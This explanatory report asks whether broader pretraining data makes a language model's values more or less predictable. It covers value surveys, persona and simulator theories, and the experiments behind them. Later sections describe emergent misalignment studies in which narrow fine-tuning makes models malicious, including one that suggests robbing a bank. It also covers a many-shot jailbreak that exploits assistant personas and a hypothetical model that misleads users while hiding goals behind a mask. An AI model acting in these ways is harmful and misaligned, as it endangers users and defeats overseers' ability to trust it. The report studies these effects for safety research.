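# Does Broader Pretraining Data Make a Model's Values More or Less Predictable?

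## What do broader data, model values and predictability mean?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of writing by people who disagree about religion, politics, family duty and much else. When someone asks the finished model for advice, its answer favours some of those people's concerns over others. Researchers dispute whether a larger and more varied corpus makes this leaning easier or harder to predict, partly because "broader", "values" and "predictable" each have several meanings.

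### From raw text to an assistant

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), a paper on models' moral choices, includes a dilemma that this report uses as an example throughout. A teacher sees a fellow teacher, who is a close friend, bullying pupils in class. The teacher can report the bullying, which might end the friendship, or stay silent.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the actual next token more probable. No one specifies what the teacher ought to do. Situations like the teacher's appear in novels, advice columns, staff handbooks and forum arguments, and they end differently in each.

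Pretraining produces a base model. Given the teacher's story, it continues the text as a similar document might, with a confession, a lecture on professional duty, or more exam questions about school ethics.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of one openly published family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of that text came from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from computer code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The developers then ran midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected set of texts. They chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and included sample instructions and worked reasoning, so after midtraining a model has seen many questions followed directly by answers.

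Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, so the teacher's question now gets a reply from one recognisable speaker, the Assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) describes the two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good replies and raise the probability of those replies. In preference optimisation, they give the model two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and train it to favour that one. If the people marking the replies prefer "report it, but speak to your friend first", the model becomes more likely to give that advice. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones.

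### Size and breadth

The breadth of a pretraining corpus is how much its text varies in author, subject, language, period and viewpoint. Breadth is different from size, which is the number of tokens. For example, a billion copies of one advice column would make a huge corpus with almost no breadth.

*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a study of a French language model, shows that a larger dataset is not necessarily more diverse. On an entropy measure of diversity, random samples of about 150 million words scored 7.61, while the full collection of 2.4 billion words scored 7.55. A deliberately varied selection of 147 million words scored 8.21.

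A corpus can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics, from politics to software, but kept only pages containing English. Their web text stops at the end of 2024, and any large collection of web pages will hold far more text from recent decades than from the nineteenth century. By contrast, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained a Swiss model on 1,811 languages, and about 40% of its pretraining text was not in English.

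Breadth of viewpoint is the hardest kind of breadth to measure. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents in the pretraining corpora were left- or right-leaning, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The political breadth of a corpus may therefore depend on a small share of its documents, and a developer could add a trillion tokens of chemistry and code without making its political content any broader.

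If Olmo 3 and Apertus answer the question about the teacher differently, we can't attribute the difference to Apertus's 1,811 languages, because the models differ in several other ways, any of which could change the answer. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, while the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times as many as Olmo 3. It also has a different architecture, a training objective designed to stop it memorising text, and post-training that covers 149 languages and includes a separate step for controversial topics.

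In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) catalogued 92 base models and tried to predict their scores on standard tests. Adding details of architecture and data to parameter and token counts improved the predictions by 3 to 28%, which is good evidence that the make-up of a corpus matters. But they warn that "existing models intertwine a number of design decisions", and few developers release the full corpus. Their analysis can show that a feature and a score are correlated, but showing that one causes the other takes a controlled experiment.

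The cleaner design fixes the number of words and changes only their variety. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) did this on a tiny scale, with 100,000 words drawn from a varying number of children. Models trained on words from more children were better at predicting unseen text but showed no clear gain on a grammar test. Neither this experiment nor the French one measured values. Fixing the number of words also has a drawback, because each added source leaves fewer words for the others.

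### What counts as a model's values

A language model's expressed values are the priorities that show in its answers and choices. Researchers can measure them without settling whether the model wants anything.

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's values in a way that can be computed. They choose a topic, such as immigration, and a set of questions that call for a judgment about it. They collect several answers to each question and estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on that topic is the average of these probabilities, for example 0.7 support, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 oppose. A value defined this way is a tendency across many answers, so a single reply is weak evidence of it.

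The values a model expresses on average depend on what the questioner asks for. Its default values are the ones it expresses when the prompt names no persona or viewpoint. Its range is every value position that some prompt can draw out. For example, a model that recommends reporting a bully by default may write a good defence of silence when asked for a speech by someone who puts friendship above everything.

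*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows this gap with very small changes of wording. The researchers gave six models, released in 2024 and 2025, short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime and knows the culprit, who might be a stranger, a colleague, a best friend or a parent. They asked three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? The models favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on average when asked what was right, and they said much the same about what they would do themselves. When asked what people do, they predicted reporting only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative, and their explanations shifted to loyalty and betrayal. The models could easily produce the loyal answer, but they didn't give it by default.

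### How researchers measure values, and what they miss

The oldest method uses surveys written for people. The usual choice is the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of people's beliefs and values, because it provides human answers from dozens of countries for comparison. The results can depend heavily on how the model generates its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 of the survey's questions to four models and measured the average squared gap between each model's answers and a country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Britain and the United States differ by 0.009 on this measure, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Libovický let one model, Mistral, reason first and sampled its answers with some randomness, it came within 0.022 of the United States, which makes it look like another Western country. When he made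 the same model always take the most probable next token, the gap rose to 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

Averages can also hide how answers to different questions are related. Among people, a view on religion helps to predict a view on working mothers. Libovický compared the patterns of these relationships in models and human populations. The pattern for the Mistral set-up with the best average match differed more from the American pattern than those of any two human populations in his comparison differed from each other.

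Another worry is that models have read the questionnaires. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found little word-for-word recall: 22 models showed none, and the worst case was 4.7%. That makes recitation an unlikely explanation. It leaves open whether a model has picked up, from all the writing about such questionnaires, which answers make a good impression. (Base models pose a further difficulty, since their survey answers are often unreliable.)

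Forced choices, such as "report" or "stay silent", are easy to count and allow no evasion, but they exclude the answer many people would give, to talk to the friend first. Dilemmas restore some of the circumstances, but answers can then depend on how the dilemma is worded. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gave models dilemmas about matters like bribery and tax in nine languages. When the text left the institutional problem implicit, answers varied more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas. When the text named the problem, the extra variation was too small to distinguish from chance. A blunt question may trigger a trained response that a subtler one would not, although the direct comparison between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

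Open-ended writing comes closest to how people use these systems. Researchers let the model answer freely, then have another model or a person score the text. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o as the scorer, and it agreed with their own judgments in 92% of the 100 cases they checked. That is reassuring about stances, which a reader can usually spot, but deeper values are harder to infer from text. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how close various texts were to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with those people's scores on an established values questionnaire. In samples from two existing datasets, only 5% and 10% of the texts appealed to the people their value labels implied. The annotators had labelled the texts by what they seemed to stand for, which is often a stereotype.

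All of these methods record what a model says, but people usually want to know what it will do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them tasks. For giving in to social pressure, stated intention and behaviour correlated at 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but at about zero when they were in separate ones. Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a later, unrelated conversation.

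### Four senses of predictable

Suppose the Assistant has told one user that the teacher should report the bully. What else does that let anyone predict?

A model's answer to one user may predict its answer to the next, who phrases the question differently or asks in Turkish. This kind of predictability is steadiness, which means that the model shows the same values whatever the wording, language or setting.

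Coherence is a property of a set of choices. A model that puts pupils' safety above friendship, and friendship above a quiet life, should also put pupils' safety above a quiet life. If it doesn't, knowing the first two preferences doesn't help predict the third.

Agreement between models means that a person can predict one model's values from another's. The six models in the crime scenarios came from five developers and all strongly favoured reporting, so a person who had tested one could have guessed the others' answers on that question.

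Foreseeability from data is the most demanding sense of predictability, because it requires predicting a model's values from the corpus before training. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues between the stances in training documents and the stances of the models trained on them. The sample of issues is small and the correlation doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that the direction of a model's views is often visible in its data.

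The strength of those views is harder to predict. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two opposed groups, mixed in eleven proportions from 0 to 100%. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly exaggerated the majority view. For example, a model trained on a 70–30 mix sided with the larger group more than 70% of the time. Letting the models reason first largely removed the exaggeration. The study used post-training data, so it can't settle what pretraining does, but it shows that even a perfect count of the opinions in a corpus wouldn't perfectly predict a model's views.

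A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness: "report" answers to ten wordings of the teacher's dilemma | 10 | 6 |
| Coherence: contradictions among 20 linked choices in one conversation | 7 | 0 |
| Agreement: dilemmas out of 100 where it matches most other models | 90 | 55 |
| Foreseeability: "report" answers out of ten forecast from its corpus | 5 | 6 |

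Anyone who has already put the dilemma to Model A can predict its next answer, but someone who had only its training corpus would have expected an even split and been badly wrong. Model B's answers vary with the wording exactly as much as its corpus implied, but they never contradict each other within a conversation. Calling either model "more predictable" is meaningless without saying in which sense.

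### Two expectations

One view is that broader data widens the range of values a model can express. Each new group of writers brings positions that the model must learn to continue convincingly, and a prompt can then elicit those positions. Libovický treats each conversation with a model as a separate survey respondent, drawing on Jacob Andreas's version of this idea, that a language model resembles a collection of agents.

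The rival expectation is that disagreements average out. With enough evidence about how people judge, the quirks of any one author or website matter less, so models trained on different corpora should arrive at a similar outlook. Ceron and colleagues offer some support for this, having found very similar stances on the eight issues in three pretraining corpora with no overlapping datasets. All three were mostly English, so the result is little evidence about the effect of including more languages. A stable average can also be politically skewed, as the surplus of left-leaning documents shows.

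Both could be right about the same corpus, because a larger sample can give a more precise estimate of the average view while also including a wider range of views. Suppose 60% of writers would report the bullying teacher, and one in a thousand holds a very unusual view of the case. A random sample of 100 writers will typically land within about five percentage points of 60%, and has about a one in ten chance of including the unusual view. With 10,000 writers, the typical error shrinks to about half a point, and the unusual view is almost certain to appear.

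But that calculation draws every writer from the same population, so it shows only that more text of the same kind steadies the average. Broader data adds text from other populations, which can move the average. If half the text now comes from a community where only 30% would report, the average drops to 45% and the majority answer flips.

Training to predict text rewards a model for matching the divisions in its corpus, so if writers split 60 to 40 on a question, the ideal base model would give the majority answer six times in ten. Training does not push it toward a compromise or toward always giving the majority answer, unless the prompt indicates which kind of writer is speaking.

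## Why would training on many authors teach a model many personas?

A base model can predict text better if it works out what kind of person is writing. Suppose that 100 writers each write about the teacher's dilemma. The teacher reports the bullying in 60 of the texts and stays silent in the other 40. Suppose also that 3 of the 60 texts and 12 of the 40 praise loyalty before the teacher decides. The teacher reports the bullying in only 3 of those 15 texts, so once a passage has praised loyalty, the best forecast for reporting drops from 60% to 20%.

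The training procedure rewards this adjustment. The penalty for each token is the logarithm of one over the probability the model gave it, so a low probability means a large penalty. On the 15 passages that praise loyalty, the average penalty for the decision is 1.20 bits if the model keeps to 60–40 and 0.72 bits if it uses the clue.

The clue also helps the model predict the rest of the text. A writer who values loyalty will probably describe the friend more warmly and the head teacher more coldly, and may end with a different regret. A model could learn each of these links separately, but a compact summary of the writer, updated as the text goes on, covers many of them at once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona roughly this way, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can be formal at work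 and casual with friends and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

Learning such a summary only helps if writers differ. If all 100 treated the dilemma alike, knowing who was writing wouldn't improve the forecast. Similarly, adding a thousand authors who write just like the existing ones makes a corpus larger, but learning a new persona wouldn't help a model predict their text.

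### Authors in a toy encyclopedia

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the argument on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labeling the articles by author.

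The network's articles contradicted one another, just as the encyclopedia's did. Of the network's articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believes everything. But the network had learned to treat each article as the work of one author. Andreas recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the fifth token of each article. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from these activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network with the average activations from A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

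Andreas also describes an earlier experiment on text by real writers, who don't fall into three groups. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

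A favourable or unfavourable attitude is much simpler than a full set of values, and Andreas accepts that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than the toy network did. Still, the argument implies that if the training authors disagree, there is no reason to expect a base model as a whole to hold a belief about anything. It represents the beliefs of whichever author the text so far suggests, which makes its values difficult to measure.

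### A simulator with many characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied this way of thinking to chatbots. Its central metaphor comes from the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra, or things it simulates. One simulator can produce characters with opposite goals, much as one novelist can write both a bully and the teacher who reports him.

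Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object commits to nothing, and simply gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. (A model that keeps private notes can avoid this by writing an object down.)

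Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters are possible at the start of a conversation and that each line rules some out. They call the remaining set a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over the characters that still fit. On this view, if a base model advises the teacher to stay silent, that isn't evidence that the model prefers loyalty, because regenerating the answer might produce a different adviser. They also deny that the underlying simulator has beliefs or goals of its own, or an authentic voice that a clever prompt could expose. It is therefore more natural to ask what range of characters a base model can produce than what its default values are.

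### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues focused mainly on base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah extended the account to post-trained models in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they say the basic idea is not new.

They claim that during pretraining, a language model learns to simulate diverse personas based on the entities in its training data, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. They also claim that post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, which is primarily what users interact with.

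The formal version of *the persona selection model* treats post-training as evidence about a character. After pretraining, the language model has a probability distribution over what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of characters likely to give the approved reply and lowers the probability of the others. If developers repeatedly reward the advice "report it, but speak to your friend first", a tactful and conscientious Assistant becomes more probable and a timid one less so. Those traits shape the model's advice about a colleague who falsifies expenses, even if no training example mentioned expenses.

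Post-training still leaves a distribution over personas, which the conversation can shift. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context. For example, a user can sometimes get a model to answer harmful questions by first showing it a long list of dialogues in which an assistant complied. Marks and colleagues interpret the list as giving the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. So the theory does not guarantee that the persona will stay steady, but it does offer a reason why it might change.

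The theory is also silent on how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the persona, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure. They describe a spectrum of possibilities:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between personas, and this mechanism can serve an aim that none of the personas has.
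- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask.

Their example of a router shows why this matters for prediction. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could switch from a well-informed persona to one whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither persona would be dishonest, but the system as a whole would mislead people, and studying the personas' values would not reveal this.

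One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with pure simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which a coin toss would decide between an easy probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the one that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Because the message was in the user's voice, a faithful simulation of the user would not favour either side of the coin. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues point out that each of the rival views has some way to explain this.

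Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, warns that models may become less persona-like as post-training gets longer and more intensive, because personas come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression rather than a measurement.

### Traits that appear early in pretraining

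If post-training selects among existing personas, they should be present before it starts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at 17 points during pretraining.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find the vector for "evil", researchers gave the base model a description of a character who means harm and asked what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They did the same with a harmless character. A second model checked that the continuations made sense and showed the intended trait. The persona vector is the average activation for the harmful continuations minus the average for the harmless ones. The test of whether it represents the trait is to add it back while the model writes, which should make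 the text more evil.

The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. In Apertus, they were present in the earliest saved copy, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished assistants, so post-training had not rebuilt these traits from scratch. In Apertus, however, versions of the evil vector from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

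Personas kept developing after the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The traits also developed at different speeds. Evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humour takes more skill with language. If they're right, a model can train on examples of a trait for a long time before it can express that trait well.

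The study covered the traits of evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. None of these is a value system like religious conservatism or secular liberalism, and a persona involves much more than one trait. Both models were also trained on broad corpora, so the results show that traits form during training on many authors, but not that the variety of authors was responsible. Showing that would require a comparison with a model trained on few authors.

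*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of several models that measures how far a model is speaking as its usual Assistant. Steering a model toward the Assistant made it more reliably helpful and harmless, and steering it away made it more likely to identify as something else. Movement along the axis during a conversation also predicted "persona drift", in which a model behaves in harmful or bizarre ways that are out of character.

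Marks and colleagues report that the same axis exists in the base versions of these models, before any post-training, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. In the finished models, the Assistant sits at one extreme of the axis, close to helpful professionals. This fairly directly supports the claim that post-training selects a region of an existing space, so the Assistant's default values probably come partly from how the corpus portrays consultants, teachers and other people whose job is to help. But the shared axis doesn't show that post-training added nothing, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-trained models have some features their base models lack, often related to refusing requests.

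### When narrow training spreads

Evidence for personas comes from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow harmful training leads to harmful behaviour in other areas.

Marks and colleagues explain what a model learns from its training data by asking what sort of person would give the answers in it. Someone who slips security flaws into another person's code without being asked is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act as a malicious Assistant. They apply the same reasoning to a harmless case, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living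 in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

If the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly malicious. A cooperative assistant would provide insecure code on request, so doing so is no longer evidence of bad character.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the persona inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. One model, trained only on bad car advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

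They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning and tested each one's effect. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

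Their reinforcement learning experiments support the same conclusion. Rewarding wrong answers produced broad misalignment, even though a reward score carries far less information than a written example of a bad answer. Wang and colleagues infer that the training probably drew on something the model already represented. The misalignment was also easy to undo. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of the insecure code.

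If such features come from pretraining, researchers should be able to identify which documents they correspond to. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four openly available models. Turning up one feature in Gemma 3, one of the four, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents often featured villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm.

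That gives the persona account a plausible source in the corpus. However, the million documents came from a public corpus used as a substitute for the models' real training data, which the developers haven't released. Also, a document can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it. For example, a newspaper report about a fire would activate a smoke-related feature even if the model had never read that report in training.

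Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models directly on the villain documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. It did when they had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers. Training on text about villains evidently isn't enough to make the Assistant behave like one. The form of the text matters too, perhaps because only a question followed by an answer counts as evidence about the Assistant.

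### A rival explanation: distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that the spread of bad behaviour is ordinary generalisation, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. It says fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on questions that resemble the training data.

They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they ran each model on its future training data and averaged the activations. They also averaged the activations for each of 822 ordinary user prompts and measured how far each prompt's average lay from that of the training data. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to the prompts for evilness from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs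 from −1 to 1, was −0.73. For the same models without the harmful training, it was −0.07.

This is a real forecast, since the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. But it is a little weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues correlated averages over sets of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. They also reported the network layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

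Three further findings count against a single, general evil persona. When Li and colleagues kept the content of a dataset but changed its format, for example by turning bad medical advice into a programming exercise, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. In Olmo 3.1, the directions in activation space that mark misalignment were similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77), but unrelated for models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%, though it should have lowered them if both datasets had activated the same persona.

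Finally, they compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of asking for a persona outright: an instruction to be evil and a set of eight evil sample answers. If fine-tuning simply switches the persona, all three should produce the same pattern. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness.

| Model | Harmful fine-tuning | Instruction to be evil | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
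| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

The contrast is clear on average, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But the effect of the evil instruction varied widely across the four models. In Olmo 3.1 it produced almost exactly the same correlation as the fine-tuning, while in Gemma 3 it produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning has a consistent pattern and prompting does not, but it is less convincing as evidence that the two involve different mechanisms.

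The two accounts also explain partly different things. Distance predicts which prompts will get bad answers, but it doesn't explain why training on wrong car advice leads the model to suggest bank robbery rather than give answers that are merely wrong. The persona account does, because a person who knowingly gives dangerous advice may well be unscrupulous in other ways. Marks and colleagues also expect context to shift the distribution over personas, so their account allows a malicious Assistant to appear more often when a prompt resembles the training data. Li and colleagues have refuted the idea that the model becomes malicious on every prompt, but Marks and colleagues never quite claimed that.

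That flexibility is also a weakness. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if Betley's models had stayed friendly, a defender of the persona account could have replied that the training had only revealed a sloppy Assistant. The best answer is that the theory predicts how training changes the weight of each persona. Malicious people write deliberate-looking flaws more often than honest people do, so malice should gain some weight even if carelessness gains more. This fits Vetter and colleagues' study, in which the fine-tuned models misbehaved in only 17 to 35% of their answers, but it would be more persuasive if someone had worked out the expected rate in advance. Even the variation in which users ask for insecure code doesn't settle the question, since adding a request to every training prompt may also make the training data less like ordinary questions.

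One result fits neither side well. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changes its meaning. Across 200 such additions, the spread in evilness scores for the same question averaged 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Distance did not predict these changes, but a more elaborate measure, fitted to the fine-tuned models' earlier answers, predicted them moderately well. It is also hard to see why a stray token should count as evidence about the Assistant's character. These damaged models, at least, were very unsteady, even though the broad pattern of their behaviour was foreseeable.

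The evidence best supports a modest version of the persona account. Models represent traits such as malice and flattery before post-training, and those representations help control what the finished assistant does. It is much less certain whether models bundle these traits into whole characters. Distance from the training data is currently a better predictor than the persona account of how far the effects of a particular piece of fine-tuning will spread.

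### Range, default values and breadth

If even the modest version is right, it is a reason to expect a broader corpus to widen a model's range of personas, at least where the added writers differ consistently from the others. But the slow development of humour suggests that a viewpoint may need to be common or simple enough for the model to learn it well. A few thousand documents from a small religious community might teach a model what its members believe without teaching it to reason convincingly as one of them.

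Default values, by contrast, depend on which persona post-training favours. Two developers could start from the same base model, reward different advice about the teacher, and end up with Assistants that disagree. But no set of examples covers every situation, and in the situations left out, the Assistant's values have to come from traits that went together in the corpus. Minder and colleagues describe the result as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which may value things that no one intended. Marks and colleagues conclude that developers should add stories about well-behaved AI to the training data.

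Broader data could make the Assistant's values either more or less predictable. In a narrow corpus, nearly everyone who gives polite, well-organised advice might also think the teacher should report the friend. Training the Assistant to be polite and well organised would then also teach it that opinion, and someone who knew the corpus could have predicted this. In a broader corpus, where such advisers take both sides, the same post-training wouldn't settle the Assistant's opinion, and its default answer might depend on small details of the examples or the prompt. But the link between manners and opinion in the narrow corpus is accidental, and it would surprise a developer who didn't know about it.

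None of these experiments varied the breadth of the pretraining data, so they can't show which effect is larger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave the question of which pretraining data shape personas to future work. Answering it would require comparing both the range and the default values of models that differ only in the variety of their pretraining authors.

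## What follows if a model is a mixture of personas?

Until someone runs that experiment, some simple mathematics can show what to expect if the persona account is roughly right. Suppose that every text a base model might write comes from one of several personas. The probability of a text is then a weighted sum:

P(text) = w₁ × P₁(text) + w₂ × P₂(text) + …

Here P₁(text) is the probability that the first persona would write the text, and w₁ is that persona's weight, its probability before the model has read anything. The weights add up to 1. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes base models this way, with an integral in place of the sum because speakers can differ in infinitely many ways.

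The formula applies to whole texts, so the model doesn't blend all the personas afresh in each sentence. As a passage grows, personas that made it probable gain weight and the others lose it. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

new w₁ = w₁ × P₁(passage) ÷ P(passage)

Suppose 1% of a corpus comes from a persona who puts loyalty to friends above everything, and each sentence in a prompt is three times as likely under this persona as under the rest of the corpus. The odds on the persona start at 1 to 99, and each sentence multiplies them by three. After five sentences the odds are 243 to 99, so the persona's weight is 71%. After six, its weight is 88%, and the model will probably advise the teacher to stay silent.

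### What adding other text does to a rare persona

Now suppose the developers double the corpus by adding text from other kinds of people, which halves the persona's starting weight to 0.5%. The table shows that this changes little. Its last column also assumes that the new text makes each sentence only twice as likely under the persona as under the rest.

| Sentences read | Starting weight 1% | Starting weight 0.5% | 0.5%, weaker clues |
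|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 45% | 29% | 7% |
| 5 | 71% | 55% | 14% |
| 6 | 88% | 79% | 24% |
| 8 | 99% | 97% | 56% |

Each halving of the starting weight delays the persona by log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.63 of a sentence. Even diluting it a hundredfold would delay the persona by only about four sentences.

Dilution matters more when the prompt does not elicit the persona. A persona's weight, averaged over all the passages the mixture would produce, equals its starting weight, because the few passages that raise it a lot balance the many that lower it slightly. Halving the starting weight therefore halves the persona's share of the model's unprompted answers. Adding other text can thus change the model's default values while barely reducing the range of values that prompts can elicit.

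The last column shows a stronger effect. If many of the new writers also praise loyalty but would still report a bully, praise of loyalty becomes weaker evidence for this persona. The model then needs more context before it adopts the persona's viewpoint, even when a user sincerely wants to hear it.

### Do real models update like this?

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether Bayes' rule describes the behavior of Llama 3.1, an assistant model with 8 billion parameters. They used yes-or-no questionnaires for five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They showed the model varying numbers of answers typical of one persona and measured how likely it was to answer a new question as that persona would.

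The model's answers followed the S-shaped curve that Bayes' rule predicts, in which the probability barely moves at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the answers in conditions left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. Steering the model's activations toward a persona shifted the curve as a higher starting weight for that persona would.

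However, each further example counted for less than the one before, so dilution is more effective than the table suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences. The loyal persona would then need about 17 sentences to reach a weight of 50%, where the simple rule requires just over four. Halving its starting weight would add nearly six more sentences instead of 0.63.

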